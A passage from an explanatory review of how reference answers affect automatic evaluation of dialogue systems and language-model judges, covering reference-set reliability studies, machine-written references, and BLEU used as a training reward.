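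Training on the deliberately bad replies raised DEB's accuracy on them to 93%. Some of this gain may come from how annotators write bad replies, which averaged 13.8 words compared with 10.1 for good ones. A metric could learn to give long replies lower scores without getting any better at judging their content.

### Adding good and poor references one at a time

Gao and colleagues tested good and poor references separately. They collected 5,000 messages from Chinese social media, each with up to 200 replies, and had 14 systems answer each message. Five people rated every answer. For each message, they computed the Pearson correlation between a metric's scores for the 14 answers and the human ratings. They called this correlation the reliability of the reference set and averaged it over 500 test messages.

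They then added ten highly rated replies to the references one at a time. Reliability rose for BERTScore and for a version of BLEU that scores the candidate against each reference separately and keeps the highest score, but not for standard BLEU, which combines matches from all the references. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because BLEU is designed to pool counts over a whole test set, and here it was scoring single replies. A more likely reason is that standard BLEU gives a high score to a reply pieced together from several references, as it did with candidate 3 in the church-bells example. Good replies differ in meaning, so a mixture of them is especially likely to be nonsense. However, standard BLEU did benefit from more references in DailyDialog++, where people wrote the candidates, so they were not such mixtures.

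When the researchers replaced the last five good references with replies to other messages, reliability fell for both metrics. This shows that irrelevant references do harm, but the experiment did not test stock answers such as "I don't know". With best-match scoring, a system that gives the same stock answer as one reference gets a perfect score, however good the other references are. Stock references could well do more harm than random replies, because systems often produce "I don't know" but seldom match a random sentence. Sai and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving stock replies out, although doing so also penalises a system when "I don't know" is the right answer.

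### Predicting whether a reference set is reliable

Measuring reliability requires human ratings, so Gao and colleagues trained a neural network, REAM#, to predict it from the message and its references. REAM# uses the language model BERT to represent each reference together with the message. Another layer compares these representations so that the prediction can reflect whether a reference adds anything new. The network then combines the representations into a single reliability prediction.

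Training penalised the difference between the predicted and the measured reliability. It also compared each reference set R for a message q with a worse set R′, which the researchers made by removing a good reply, adding an irrelevant one or swapping one for the other. If f is the network's prediction and Δ a fixed margin, the added penalty was

max(0, Δ − f(q, R) + f(q, R′))

The penalty is zero only when the network scores the better set higher by at least Δ.

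The table gives the average reliability that Gao and colleagues measured for randomly chosen sets of references.

| References per message | BLEU, best match | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.340 | 0.355 |
| 5 | 0.379 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.402 | 0.404 |
| 20 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
| 30 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 40 | 0.425 | 0.431 |

For both metrics, going from three references to ten helped more than going from ten to forty. The network's average predictions were within 0.014 of these figures. Its predictions for single messages had a mean squared error of about 0.006, so they were typically off by about 0.08, which is more than the gain from going from three references to ten.

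The researchers used REAM# to choose references automatically. Starting from one reply, they tried the others in turn and kept those that raised the predicted reliability, until they had ten. Reliability rose from 0.246 to 0.331 for best-match BLEU and from 0.288 to 0.389 for BERTScore. But the random sets of ten in the table had higher reliability, at 0.402 and 0.404. The two experiments may differ in some detail, but it isn't clear that choosing references this way is better than picking them at random.

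REAM# may be more useful for guiding writers. In a small trial with 30 messages, annotators who saw its predictions produced fairly reliable reference sets after writing a few replies. Those who did not see the predictions progressed unevenly, and some of their large sets were worse than much smaller sets written with the predictions.

### Replies generated by programs

Gangal, Jhamtani and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Reference Augmentation*, tried to avoid the cost of human writers. Their program starts from a human reference, fetches other plausible replies from knowledge sources, and adapts them to read naturally in the conversation. This scales more easily than collecting replies by hand, which they point out is expensive and slow. Gupta and colleagues needed about 27,000 handwritten replies for a single test set. Gangal and colleagues appear to have tested their references on Gupta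 and colleagues' human ratings, which allows a direct comparison with the handwritten ones.

Language models have since made it easier to generate replies. *DRE* had GPT-4 write, then revise, five good and five deliberately bad replies for each context in two dialogue collections that lacked them. If GPT-4 tends to answer in particular ways, metrics based on these replies may give higher scores to systems that answer similarly, as happened with GPT-5.5's pseudo-references in translation.

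*RADE* used generated replies more cautiously. A program wrote a second reply to each message, and people rated it using the recorded reply as a benchmark. They could also correct the recorded reply's score. This avoids treating either reply as ideal, but raters may favour replies that resemble the benchmark.

### More references or a larger test set

Dreyer and Marcu's data showed that a larger test set can often replace extra references in translation. Results on the full DailyDialog test set suggest that this is less true in dialogue. With one reference for each of 6,740 contexts, human replies had a BLEU-2 score of 5.1, lower than the scores of all three neural networks that wrote their own replies (5.2 to 6.6). With several references per context, the human replies scored 16.4 and the best network scored 10.6.

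People scored below the networks on too many contexts for chance to explain, so something must have consistently favoured the networks. The networks had presumably learned from other DailyDialog conversations and therefore wrote in the style of the recorded replies, while crowd workers did not. Literal systems have a similar advantage in translation, which also persists however large the test set is. Adding references may have overcorrected for the networks' advantage, though, because each human reply came from the same worker who had written the other new references for that context.

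The two fields also agree that extra references help separate people from machines, as they did in Dreyer and Marcu's data, and that the benefit levels off after a handful. On single Arabic sentences, three extra references raised BLEU's correlation with human judgment by 0.17. In dialogue, four extra replies raised BLEU-2's Pearson correlation by 0.11, from a much lower starting point. Each extra reference therefore helps no more in dialogue than in translation, but in dialogue nothing else makes up for having only one.

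Poor references also seem to do more harm in dialogue than in translation. Translation rewrites with the wrong tense still improved BLEU because they shared most of their words and meaning with a correct translation, whereas a reply to a different message has nothing useful in common with a good answer.

### Giving a judge the right answer

Language-model judges can read the whole conversation, so they need references less than BLEU does. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether references still help these judges when the question is difficult. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions in two-turn conversations, with full answers, spending about an hour on each question. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for those 40, and the researchers corrected 15 that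 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges and picked the correct answer from each pair. They did this with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human reference. The table gives their agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It separates the questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly.

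| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Human answer | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

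The judges were unreliable without a human reference on questions they could not answer, and using their own wrong answers as references mostly made them worse. Newer models can answer more of these questions, but the same problem should arise with any question a judge cannot answer.

Machine-written references also helped when they were correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average kappa for marking single answers was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's, a difference within the margin of error. It was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Krumdick and colleagues therefore recommend that people at least check machine-written references. They also warn that a judge tends to overrate its own answers, especially when its own answer is the reference.

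*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) deliberately replaced correct reference answers with false ones. Judges sometimes overruled the false reference and accepted a correct answer, which counted as a failure because they had been instructed to follow the reference. In a translation or dialogue test with occasional bad references, this would be an advantage, provided the judge is right.

### When there is no single right answer

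Krumdick and colleagues deliberately left out MT-Bench's open-ended tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) argues that a reference helps a judge when it is the only acceptable answer and hurts when it is one of many. On 500 pairs where the reference determined the correct answer, providing it raised the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.65 to 0.92, partly because a correct answer repeated the reference. On 310 summaries, a reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods, so the evidence of harm is weak.

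Other work from 2026 found that references help on open-ended tasks too. *RAVEL* (2026) compared a judge's choice between two pieces of writing with people's ratings. When models had written the whole text, the judge's choice matched people's ratings in only 56% of cases without a reference. The reference contributed more than the scoring rubric. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that good references made 11 judges more accurate across five benchmarks. Models trained using such judges scored up to 19.2 points higher on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, than models that had only learned to imitate the references.

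A casual reply is much less useful to a judge as a reference than a good essay, which can show what standard to expect even if the candidate takes another approach. For example, if someone says "I like dancing and swimming, what about you?", knowing that "I paint in my free time" is a good answer hardly helps a judge assess "I do not have time for hobbies right now".

### BLEU as a training reward

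References from strong models have even made BLEU useful for training chatbots. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first checked how often BLEU agreed with users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and compare two models' answers. For each of 889 prompts, the researchers predicted that users would prefer the answer that scored higher on BLEU against references written by other models.

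With five references, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer and 77.6% for a large *reward model*, a neural network trained to predict human preferences. The quality of the references mattered more than their number. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, while one from a very small Qwen model gave 60.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references gave only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers.

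Chang and colleagues then used BLEU for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They trained on the 5,000 prompts for which the starting model's answers had scored lowest. The references came from an existing collection written partly by people and partly by models. The table gives the average result on four instruction-following tests, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

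| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as the reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |

BLEU came close to the reward model for two of the three starting models. For Llama, it slightly beat the reward model, but imitation did better than both. Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen models without knowing which model wrote which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second researcher may have preferred the reward model's answers more often.

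Large differences between the tasks may explain why BLEU succeeds here but fails on DailyDialog. One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer had the same figure (6.1 billion) and the same language headings as the reference, so BLEU could reward both the right fact and the right format. Answers to such prompts are also often long enough to contain hundreds of n-grams, while a reply in conversation may have only ten words. Chance matches and mismatches can partly cancel out within one long answer, as they do over many sentences in translation.

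BLEU did poorly on mathematics, even though the problems have a single right answer, because people can write the same result in different ways. It did well on writing tasks despite the variety of possible answers. These results support using BLEU with strong references for long answers to specific requests, but they give little reason to trust it for small talk, where a good reply may share neither facts nor format with any reference.
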